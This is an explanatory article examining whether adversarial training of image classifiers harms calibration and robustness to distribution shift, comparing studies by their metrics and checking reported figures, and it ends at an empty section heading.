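# Does adversarial training harm calibration and robustness to distribution shift?

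## What are adversarial training, calibration and distribution shift?

Adversarial training is a way of making machine-learning models harder to attack. During training, an algorithm alters each input slightly, within a fixed limit, to raise the model's error as much as possible, and the model learns from the altered inputs instead of the originals. The method addresses a weakness that researchers have studied mostly in image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a list of classes. A change too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier give the wrong class. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example.

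Suppose a hospital team uses adversarial training to harden a classifier of medical scans. Staff had relied on the old classifier's confidence scores to decide which scans to send to a physician, and it had worked reasonably well on images from new clinics and scanners. The team now wants to know whether the training has damaged the classifier's calibration or its robustness to distribution shift. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later. Published studies disagree about how adversarial training affects both properties. For damaged images, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) found no consensus in the literature, as they report in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. Comparing such studies takes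 care because experimenters must make several choices in defining adversarial training, calibration and distribution shift.

### Training against the worst case

Standard training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss L, a measure of error, as small as possible on the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that formula:

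$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,\ x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of N training images, $y_i$ is its correct label, $\delta_i$ is a change to that image, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For each image, the inner maximisation finds the allowed change that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts θ to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. If $\mathcal{S}$ contains only the zero change, the formula is the same as standard training.

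Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which runs as follows for each training image:

1. Pick a random starting change inside the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For every pixel value, this gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply.
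3. Move the image a small step of size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set: wherever the total change has gone over the limit, cut it back to the limit, and keep every pixel value within its valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then use the final image in an ordinary training update.

When the limit applies to each pixel value separately, one round of steps 2 to 4 reads

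$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where $x^{t}$ is the image after t rounds, y is its label, sgn keeps only the sign of the gradient and Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues allowed a change of 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255 and took seven steps of size 2. A pixel value of 100 could therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start put it at 105 and the gradient kept pointing upwards, it would go to 107, then to 109, and the projection would pull it back to 108, where it would stay. Seven extra gradient computations per update make training roughly eight times as expensive. A single large step, the fast gradient sign method, costs much less but explores the allowed set poorly, and some studies use it only for small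 limits.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests but does not prove that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. The same uncertainty affects tests of robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every allowed change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that an attack gives only an upper bound on this share, because a stronger attack might make the classifier get more images wrong.

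The allowed set depends on the norm, which measures the size of a change, and the perturbation budget ε, which limits that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, so an attacker may alter the whole image a little. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker may concentrate it in a few places. With pixel values rescaled from 0 to 1, Croce and colleagues' benchmark uses ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it uses ε = 4/255 for ℓ∞.

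These budgets allow quite different changes to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 × 3 colours). The ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker move all of them by 8/255, a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ2 budget lets an attacker move one value by half its full range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits. Neither budget covers all the changes the other allows, so calling a model "adversarially trained" is not very informative unless the norm and budget are also given.

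### Calibration and its measurement

A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these usually serves as the model's confidence in its prediction. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration of calibration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level p:

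$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, Y the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. A finite test set rarely holds many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers sort predictions into M groups, or bins, of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its share of the n predictions:

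$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

The following invented example has 1,000 predictions in three groups.

| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
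| 0.8 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.755 | | ECE = 0.075 |

In the two upper groups the classifier is overconfident, meaning its confidence exceeds its accuracy. In the lowest group it is underconfident. Because the ECE formula takes absolute values, a study that reports only ECE doesn't show whether the error comes from overconfidence or underconfidence. A second classifier with the same 75.5% accuracy but a confidence of 0.68 on every prediction would have the same ECE of 0.075, all of it from underconfidence. The difference matters to the hospital team because overconfidence lets wrong diagnoses through without review, while underconfidence sends physicians scans that the classifier had read correctly.

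ECE also depends on how predictions are binned, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel out. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Minderer and colleagues warn there that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased. Small differences in ECE between papers with different binning are therefore weak evidence of a difference in calibration.

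### Temperature scaling

Much miscalibration consists of confidence that is consistently too high or too low, and temperature scaling often removes most of it. This method divides all of a model's logits by one positive number T before the softmax. A T above 1 spreads the probabilities out and lowers confidence, while a T below 1 does the opposite. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the confidence is 0.84 at T = 1, 0.63 at T = 2 and 0.98 at T = 0.5. Dividing by T doesn't change which logit is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

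To choose T, developers take labelled data the model has not trained on and pick the value that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, from 16.53% to 1.26%. On a set of Reuters news articles, scaling raised the model's ECE slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%. This can happen because the procedure optimises likelihood, not ECE.

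A single value of T cannot correct every pattern of miscalibration. In the table above, a T large enough to bring the top group down from 0.95 towards 0.85 would also lower the confidence of the bottom group, which was already underconfident. Guo and colleagues also assume that the data used to fit T come from the same distribution as the test data, which is false by definition under distribution shift. The method is still a standard reference point. *VOLTA*, an April 2026 preprint on calibrated deep learning, describes it as simple and effective, but also cites work that found rescaled models less well calibrated than reported. Minderer and colleagues measure calibration both before and after scaling, which is more informative than either measurement alone. Scaling removes miscalibration that comes from the general level of confidence, which a developer can easily correct, so any gap left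 afterwards reflects a deeper mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

### Confidence as a ranking

The hospital team may care less about whether 0.8 means 80% than about whether wrong predictions get lower scores than right ones. This property is separate from calibration, and the usual measure of it is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means random order and 1 means perfect separation. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC to ECE for language models, because their self-reported confidence is often poorly calibrated even when higher confidence does indicate that an answer is more likely to be right.

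Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, use two imaginary stock-market models to show how much calibration can differ from the ability to separate right predictions from wrong ones. Model A is right 95% of the time and states a confidence of 0.95 on every prediction, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for picking out its mistakes. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but states 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.40 if the two confidence values fall into different bins, yet an investor who ignored every prediction at 0.4 would never lose money.

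Recalibration mostly leaves the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) argues that a correction that preserves the order of the scores cannot improve a model's ability to separate classes, and concludes that calibration is easier to fix afterwards than class separation. Temperature scaling preserves that order when there are only two classes, but with more it can reorder inputs. For example, an image with logits of 3, 2 and −10 has a confidence of 0.73, and one with logits of 3, 1.2 and 1.2 has a confidence of 0.75. At T = 2 these confidences become 0.62 and 0.55, so the first image now ranks higher. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling mostly improved the ranking across the 523 ImageNet classifiers they studied.

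### Kinds of distribution shift

The simplest way to produce a distribution shift is to corrupt the test images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of synthetic corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. It also introduced a smaller counterpart, CIFAR-10-C. In the fog corruption, an algorithm draws a different cloud over each photograph. No attacker chooses the fog to fool the classifier, so the test measures average performance over a range of corruptions, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case among small perturbations. Fog also changes an image far more than the usual ε allows. The adversarial training objective therefore does not guarantee robustness to fog, and any benefit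 or harm is indirect.

Natural shifts come from newly collected data. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original collection procedures as closely as possible. The images were unedited and the classes were the same, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

A third kind of shift breaks a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not everywhere. To test this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photos of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The bird's shape is the core feature, which determines the label everywhere, and the background is the spurious feature. In training, waterbirds mostly appear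 over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also tests on Waterbirds, including a version with corrected labels and one that changes the mix of species within the rare group.

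The categories overlap. ObjectNet, for example, is a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied scenes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) classifies it as a natural shift because its images are unmodified, while *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) treats it as a test in which spurious correlations no longer hold. Both descriptions are fair, since the first is based on where the images came from and the second is based on which features still predict the label.

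### Scoring robustness to shift

The most direct score is raw shifted accuracy, the share of shifted test images that the model gets right. This is what a user will experience, but it depends on both how accurate the model was to start with and how much accuracy it lost. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50, a widely used network, made fewer errors on ImageNet-C than the older AlexNet. But ResNet-50 also had a much lower error rate on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%. When they measured only the increase in error caused by the corruptions, ResNet-50 looked no more robust than AlexNet, and perhaps less so.

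Relative accuracy, which is shifted accuracy divided by clean accuracy, is meant to account for a model's starting point. *Explicit Tradeoffs* compares models by this ratio. However, a model can have a lower ratio just because its clean accuracy is lower, as results on the rebuilt test sets show. Across many models, each extra point of accuracy on the original test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Suppose a model with 95% clean accuracy scores 88% on the new CIFAR-10 images. At a slope of 1.7, a model on the same trend with 87% clean accuracy would score about 74%. Their ratios would be 0.93 and 0.86, even though both follow the trend. The ratio can therefore mislead whenever a hardened model and its predecessor differ in clean accuracy.

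Taori and colleagues' answer is effective robustness. They plotted clean against shifted accuracy for 78 ImageNet models trained without any special measures for robustness and fitted a trend line β. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below that line:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\right)$$

The table takes a pair of models from their paper and adds an invented baseline, to show how the scores can disagree.

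| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Raw shifted accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| Relative accuracy | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Shifted accuracy expected from the baseline (invented) | 66% | 78% |
| Effective robustness | +9 points | −2 points |

Model B wins by a point on raw accuracy and loses clearly on the other two scores. It is still the better choice for a user who cares only about the shifted data, but this can't be seen from effective robustness (ρ). Taori and colleagues note that a training method can raise ρ while lowering both clean and shifted accuracy. They therefore also report relative robustness, which is the difference in shifted accuracy between a treated model and its untreated original, and is not the same as relative accuracy. The reliability of ρ also depends on how well its baseline predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy. The prediction was almost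 perfect on the rebuilt ImageNet test, with an r² of 1.00, but weaker on one set of video frames, where r² was 0.83. On a test like the second, a small positive or negative ρ may just be scatter around the line.

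## Does adversarial training harm calibration on ordinary test data?

Adversarial training usually harms calibration on CIFAR-10, at least for models trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Their confidence tends to fall well below their accuracy, which raises ECE. Weak evidence suggests that it also harms calibration on ImageNet. Two groups studied largely the same public collection of CIFAR-10 models and reached opposite conclusions, which makes the literature look more divided than it is. Croce and colleagues found that robust models, meaning models that keep much of their accuracy under attack, were worse calibrated than a standard model. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, reported a much lower ECE for robust models than for standard ones. The disagreement stems from one number reported for standard models, which is very hard to interpret as an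 ordinary ECE.

### Underconfidence in the RobustBench models

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for defences against adversarial attacks. Croce and colleagues measured the ECE of its downloadable models on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, using 15 bins of equal width. Their standard model had an ECE of 4%. The models hardened against ℓ∞ attacks averaged 21%, and the worst reached 70%.

To find out whether each model was overconfident or underconfident, they also looked for the temperature T that gave it the lowest ECE, trying 1,000 values from 0.001 to 1 and their reciprocals. For most robust models the best T was below 1, which means they were underconfident. The only overconfident models in the ℓ∞ comparison were the standard model and one from Ding and colleagues, whose method tries to push the decision boundary as far as possible from each training image instead of defending against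 changes of one fixed size.

Temperature scaling mattered more for the robust models than for the standard one, and it removed much of the difference in calibration between them. Some of the difference remained even at the best temperature, so uniform underconfidence doesn't explain all of it. Croce and colleagues concluded that developers of robust models should also work on calibration during training.

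Models trained against ℓ2 attacks mostly showed the same pattern, with two exceptions. Before scaling, one had an ECE of 1.41%, compared with 3.71% for the standard model. After scaling, a different one had an ECE of 1.00%, compared with 1.11% for the standard model, but that difference is too small to mean much given how sensitive ECE is to binning. The 1.41% result is more interesting because it shows that an adversarially trained model can be well calibrated without any correction.

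The main weakness of this analysis is that it compares dozens of robust models with a single standard one. The robust models also differ from it in architecture, loss function and sometimes training data, so the 21% average reflects more than adversarial training. For example, architecture seems to explain much of the 70% ECE of the model by Pang and colleagues. That model appears to be the one Grabinski and colleagues list with a clean accuracy of 85%. If so, its average confidence was only about 15%, barely above the 10% minimum for a ten-class problem. It normalises the network's internal features and the weights of its last layer. When Grabinski and colleagues trained the same architecture without adversarial examples, it was still much less confident than other models.

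The 70% model alone doesn't explain the 21% average, though. The collection held 39 ℓ∞ models for CIFAR-10, and if the average includes all of them, leaving that one out would lower it to just under 20%.

### The opposite result from matched models

Grabinski and colleagues partly addressed this problem by matching architectures. They collected 71 robust models from RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each CIFAR architecture, they trained a standard counterpart for 125 epochs (passes through the training data), without adversarial examples or any other robustness method. This rules out architecture as an explanation for differences between the paired models, but extra training data could still explain them, because some robust models had used it and the counterparts never did.

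They measured ECE on clean images and under two attacks, PGD and Squares. Squares makes random changes and watches only the model's output. These are their averages for CIFAR-10, with standard deviations across models:

| Test images | Standard models | Robust models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.67 ± 0.12 | 0.19 ± 0.15 |
| Attacked with PGD | 0.68 ± 0.11 | 0.27 ± 0.17 |
| Attacked with Squares | 0.66 ± 0.12 | 0.21 ± 0.14 |

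The 0.19 for robust models on clean images is close to the 21% that Croce and colleagues measured. The two studies differ much more on standard models, with 4% in one and 67% in the other.

### Can a 95% accurate model have an ECE of 0.67?

Grabinski and colleagues describe their standard models as highly overconfident. Suppose that such a model is overconfident in every bin. The absolute values in the ECE formula then make no difference, and the weighted gaps add up to the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy:

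$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\left(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\right) = \overline{\mathrm{conf}} - \mathrm{acc} \le 1 - \mathrm{acc}$$

Confidence can't exceed 1, so a model with 95% accuracy can have an ECE of at most 0.05. Most of the standard CIFAR-10 models in the paper's appendix are about 95% accurate. The two exceptions are 86.5% and 76.3% accurate, so their ECEs can be at most 0.14 and 0.24, and no mixture of these models could have an average ECE of 0.67.

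An ECE of 0.67 would be possible if the standard models were extremely underconfident. The overconfident bins of a 95% accurate model can contribute at most 0.05, so the underconfident bins would have to contribute at least 0.62. The model's average confidence could then be no higher than 0.38. This contradicts the high confidence that Grabinski and colleagues observed in nearly all of these models' predictions, right and wrong.

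Another possibility lies in their definition of ECE, which has an adjustable exponent p:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_p = \left(\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

(They write it as an expectation over confidence levels; this is the version for binned data.) With p = 1 it is the usual ECE. A higher p gives large gaps more weight, and as p grows the result approaches the largest gap in any bin, however few images that bin contains. No gap exceeds 1, so raising the gaps to a power above 1 cannot increase them, and the sum stays at or below 0.05 for an overconfident model with 95% accuracy. Taking the root gives an upper limit of $0.05^{1/p}$, which is 0.22 for p = 2. A value of 0.67 would require a p of at least about 7.5.

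Grabinski and colleagues do not state the exponent or the binning behind their averages in the main text or the appendices, so it is unknown how they arrived at 0.67.

The figures for attacked images make an ordinary ECE look even less likely. The standard models score between 0.66 and 0.68 in all three rows of the table, although their accuracy is about 95% on clean images and, in the appendix, 0% under AutoAttack, a battery of attacks that includes a version of PGD. ECE equals average confidence when a model gets everything wrong, but is at most 0.05 when an overconfident model gets 95% right. The reported measure therefore seems not to depend on how often the model is wrong. Average confidence on wrong predictions would show this pattern, but then the 0.19 for robust models would be surprisingly low, since confidence on a ten-class problem can't fall below 0.1. The 0.19 also agrees well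 with an ordinary ECE from another group, so no simple explanation fits both columns.

Grabinski and colleagues have released their standard models, so someone could check the figure by recomputing it. Until someone does, the figure is not good evidence that standard models are worse calibrated.

The figure of 0.19 for robust models is easier to interpret. Most of those in the list classify 80% to 90% of clean images correctly, so overconfidence alone could give them an ECE of at most 0.1 to 0.2, and only if they were certain of every prediction. They are not, since Grabinski and colleagues found them generally less confident than standard models. If 0.19 is an ordinary ECE, much of it must come from underconfidence, as Croce and colleagues found. It would also be several times higher than 0.05, the most an overconfident standard model with 95% accuracy could reach.

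### Two meanings of "overconfident"

The claim in the title of Grabinski and colleagues' paper doesn't depend on the 0.67. They define overconfidence as a model's average confidence on the predictions it gets wrong, and underconfidence as the average shortfall from full confidence on those it gets right. Neither is the usual comparison of confidence with accuracy, so a model can become less overconfident in this sense while its calibration gets worse, as in this invented example:

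| | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Mean confidence when right | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mean confidence overall | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | +0.03 | −0.21 |

The robust model is much less overconfident than the standard model by Grabinski and colleagues' definition, at 0.45 against 0.80. But its average confidence is 21 percentage points below its accuracy, while the standard model's is 3 points above. ECE is never smaller than this gap, so the robust model's ECE must be at least 0.21.

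If the hospital team sends every scan with a confidence below 0.75 to a physician, it will miss many of the standard model's mistakes and refer a large share of the scans that the robust model read correctly. The team could compensate by lowering the threshold for the robust model, as long as correct predictions still get higher confidence than wrong ones.

Grabinski and colleagues write that robust models "are not always better calibrated than vanilla models especially on clean data", where "vanilla" means standard. They repeat this when they discuss using confidence to detect attacks, and add that the consistent advantage of robust models is lower overconfidence. These statements are hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere in the paper that robust models have a significantly lower ECE on all kinds of test images, but they are compatible with the RobustBench result. Both studies found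 that robust CIFAR-10 models are less confident, and a model that is less confident on all images will also be less confident when it is wrong.

### ImageNet and a wider range of architectures

The CIFAR-10 result may not hold on ImageNet. Grabinski and colleagues tested five robust ImageNet models and found that they were less overconfident and had lower ECE than standard models. They warned that five models were too few for general conclusions, and all five were ResNets, a family of related convolutional networks.

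Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, evaluated 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers on nine properties, including accuracy, calibration and several kinds of robustness. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, they compared 11 adversarially trained models with standard models of the same or nearly the same architecture. The pairs included ResNet-type networks, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional design) and several vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. On average, the standard models had 82% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.0056, while the adversarially trained models had 74% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.0068.

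The second difference is small and uncertain. Hesse and colleagues mark it as significant only at p < 0.2, not at their next threshold of 0.1. If adversarial training had no effect on calibration, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance in more than one comparison in ten, whereas the usual threshold is one in twenty. The 11 pairs also contain less information than their number suggests, because six of them use ConvNeXt networks, and two of the standard ConvNeXts each appear in two pairs. In their main text, Hesse and colleagues speak of a "trend" and leave calibration out of their summary of what adversarial training does. This cautious wording fits the data better than the firmer statement in their appendix that adversarial training impairs calibration across a diverse set of models.

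#### Why the ImageNet figures are so small

An error of 0.0068 may look negligible beside the 0.21 on CIFAR-10, but the two numbers are on different scales. Hesse and colleagues combined two measures. One is ordinary ECE with 15 bins. The other is adaptive calibration error (ACE), which looks at each class separately and sets its confidence ranges according to the data instead of fixing them in advance:

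$$\mathrm{ACE} = \frac{1}{CR}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left|\mathrm{acc}(r,c)-\mathrm{conf}(r,c)\right|$$

Here C is the number of classes and R the number of ranges per class. In its usual form, ACE considers the probability that a model gives to every class for every image, and not only to the class it predicts. With 1,000 classes, nearly all of these probabilities are close to zero and so are the gaps, which makes the average tiny. The reported calibration error is the geometric mean of the two measures:

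$$\mathrm{CE} = \sqrt{\mathrm{ECE}\times\mathrm{ACE}}$$

A model with an ECE of 0.05 and an ACE of 0.0006 would have a combined score of about 0.0055, even though its confidence would be off by five percentage points on average.

The square root also makes differences look smaller. The score rose by 21%, from 0.0056 to 0.0068, but the product of ECE and ACE rose by about 47% (treating the averages as if they belonged to one typical model). Both measures might have risen by 21%, or ECE might have risen by 47% with no change in ACE. The combined score doesn't show how much each measure changed, or whether the adversarially trained models were overconfident or underconfident, so it can't confirm that the underconfidence found on CIFAR-10 also occurs on ImageNet.

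The difference of 0.0012 in calibration error associated with adversarial training is less than half the standard deviation across the whole collection, which was 0.0027 with the extremes left out. Among 14 convolutional networks, the average calibration error was 0.0026 with training on a larger version of ImageNet and 0.0048 without it. If adversarial training does harm calibration on ImageNet, the average effect seems to be smaller than that of the amount of training data.

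#### The attempt to reproduce the earlier result

Because their finding contradicted that of Grabinski and colleagues, Hesse and colleagues repeated the comparison on a similar, narrower set of models: ResNet18, ResNet50 and a wider variant, WRN-50-2, each in a standard and a robust version. This time they used plain ECE, which averaged 0.2722 for the standard models and 0.0876 for the robust ones, so adversarial training now appeared to greatly improve calibration. They concluded that the choice of models had caused the disagreement, a problem that affects much of the research on this topic.

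Another of their results suggests that a single network may be responsible. For a different comparison, they report an average ECE of 0.0396 for five standard ResNets, including ResNet18 and ResNet50. If these were the same trained models, the arithmetic is as follows:

1. The five ResNets have a combined ECE of 5 × 0.0396 = 0.198, so ResNet18 and ResNet50 together have at most 0.198.
2. ResNet18, ResNet50 and WRN-50-2 have a combined ECE of 3 × 0.2722 = 0.817.
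3. WRN-50-2 must therefore have an ECE of at least 0.817 − 0.198 = 0.619.

An ECE of 0.62 can come from overconfidence only if a model gets at least 62% of its test images wrong. The standard models in the 11 pairs, including WRN-50-2, averaged 82% accuracy. If WRN-50-2's accuracy was close to that, it must have been severely underconfident. The reproduction's result would then come from one underconfident standard network, whereas Grabinski and colleagues attributed theirs to overconfident standard networks.

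An ECE that high would probably also raise the average for standard training in the comparison of 11 pairs. The other ten pairs alone might well show a clearer disadvantage for adversarial training. Hesse and colleagues could easily check this by reporting ECE and its direction for each pair.

Across all 326 models, adversarial robustness had almost no relationship with calibration error (rank correlation 0.07, p = 0.23). This is weak evidence about adversarial training itself, because the models differ in robustness for many other reasons. For instance, one recipe with long training and heavy data augmentation, but no adversarial examples, raised the robustness score from 0.12 to 0.47 and lowered the calibration error from 0.0044 to 0.0030. (The robustness score came from two fairly simple attacks. Under AutoAttack, the same models scored only 0.05.) Pooling such models with adversarially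 trained ones could easily hide an effect of adversarial training in either direction.

### Does confidence still separate right from wrong?

Consistently low confidence does less harm if right predictions still get higher confidence than wrong ones. Grabinski and colleagues measured this ranking by AUROC on clean CIFAR-10 images. A standard WRN-28-10 network scored 0.93, while two robust networks with the same architecture scored 0.88 and 0.90. For a smaller architecture, the standard network scored 0.90 and two robust ones scored 0.85 and 0.89. At an AUROC of 0.93, a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one about 7% of the time, compared with about 12% at 0.88.

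Averaged over all the CIFAR-10 models, standard and robust networks differed only slightly on clean images. On ImageNet, the standard model's confidence also best separated correct from incorrect predictions. Under PGD attacks, the standard WRN-28-10's AUROC fell to 0.28, meaning that its mistakes usually had higher confidence than its correct answers, while the robust networks stayed above 0.95. Someone who expects attacks may therefore accept slightly worse results on clean images.

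More recent work suggests that the loss depends heavily on the method. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested six existing adversarial training methods and one of their own as selective classifiers, which may decline to answer when uncertain. They used the same architecture, training budget and attack settings for every method, trained each model with three random seeds and repeated the tests with four kinds of data augmentation. They didn't include a standard model, so their benchmark only compares adversarial training methods with one another.

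Their main measure is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Coverage is the share of images for which the system accepts its own prediction, and generalised risk is the share of all images on which it accepts a wrong one. AUGRC averages this risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It is also the probability that, of two images drawn at random, the first is misclassified and has a higher confidence than the second. If e is the error rate, this gives

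$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + e(1-e)(1-\mathrm{AUROC})$$

The first term covers pairs in which both predictions are wrong, and the second covers pairs in which only the first prediction is wrong. So AUGRC can improve either because a model makes fewer mistakes or because it ranks them better.

Sournac and colleagues found that higher accuracy under attack didn't reliably bring better selective classification. They averaged their results over clean images and images attacked with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, had an accuracy of 68.05% and an AUGRC of 7.85% (lower is better). IKL-AT, a 2024 method that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and altered images, had a higher accuracy of 69.90% but a worse AUGRC of 8.00%. AT-AWP, which also perturbs the network's weights during training, had almost the same accuracy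 as plain adversarial training, 68.07%, but a worse AUGRC of 8.02%. TRADES-AWP, however, improved on plain adversarial training in both measures, with an accuracy of 70.29% and an AUGRC of 7.68%.

These averages don't show that IKL-AT did worse than plain adversarial training only on clean images, where its AUGRC was 4.16% against 3.17%. On attacked images, its AUGRC was better, at 11.83% against 12.53% when averaged over the four kinds of augmentation, although Sournac and colleagues emphasise failures under attack.

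The results with basic augmentation are especially useful for judging ranking on clean images, because the six existing methods all had a clean accuracy of about 85%. The AUROC values in this table follow from the formula above and the published averages, so they are approximate:

| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy | Clean AUGRC | Implied clean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.6% | 85.1% | 2.79% | 0.87 |
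| AT-AWP | 53.6% | 85.3% | 2.96% | 0.85 |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 84.5% | 3.83% | 0.80 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.9% | 84.9% | 3.58% | 0.81 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 85.0% | 3.48% | 0.81 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50.4% | 85.0% | 3.67% | 0.80 |
| EV-AT | 55.4% | 88.2% | 2.20% | 0.86 |

The two existing methods with the highest accuracy under attack, IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP, were clearly worse than plain adversarial training at ranking their predictions on ordinary images. But TRADES-EMFF ranked its predictions just as poorly and was the least accurate under attack, so there isn't a simple trade-off between the two properties. All four methods with an AUROC of about 0.80 train the model to give similar outputs for a clean image and its altered version, while plain adversarial training and AT-AWP fit the correct label on the altered image. Six methods are too few to show that this difference causes the poorer ranking.

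The AUGRC of plain adversarial training varied quite a lot between random seeds here, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points. With another augmentation, which blanks out part of each training image, the standard deviation was only 0.12 points, and the gap between plain adversarial training and IKL-AT was wider, with implied AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.77 respectively.

EV-AT, Sournac and colleagues' own method, had the best averages over clean and attacked images, with an accuracy of 71.84% and an AUGRC of 6.52%. Its network estimates the evidence for each class, and training penalises changes in this evidence under attack. On clean images with basic augmentation, its implied AUROC is about the same as plain adversarial training's, so its lower AUGRC there comes mostly from making fewer mistakes. It still avoided the poorer ranking of IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP while reaching a similar accuracy under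 attack. Sournac and colleagues also designed the benchmark, and an independent test that included a standard model would show how much of standard training's ranking ability EV-AT preserves.

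## Why does adversarial training lower confidence, and can this be corrected?

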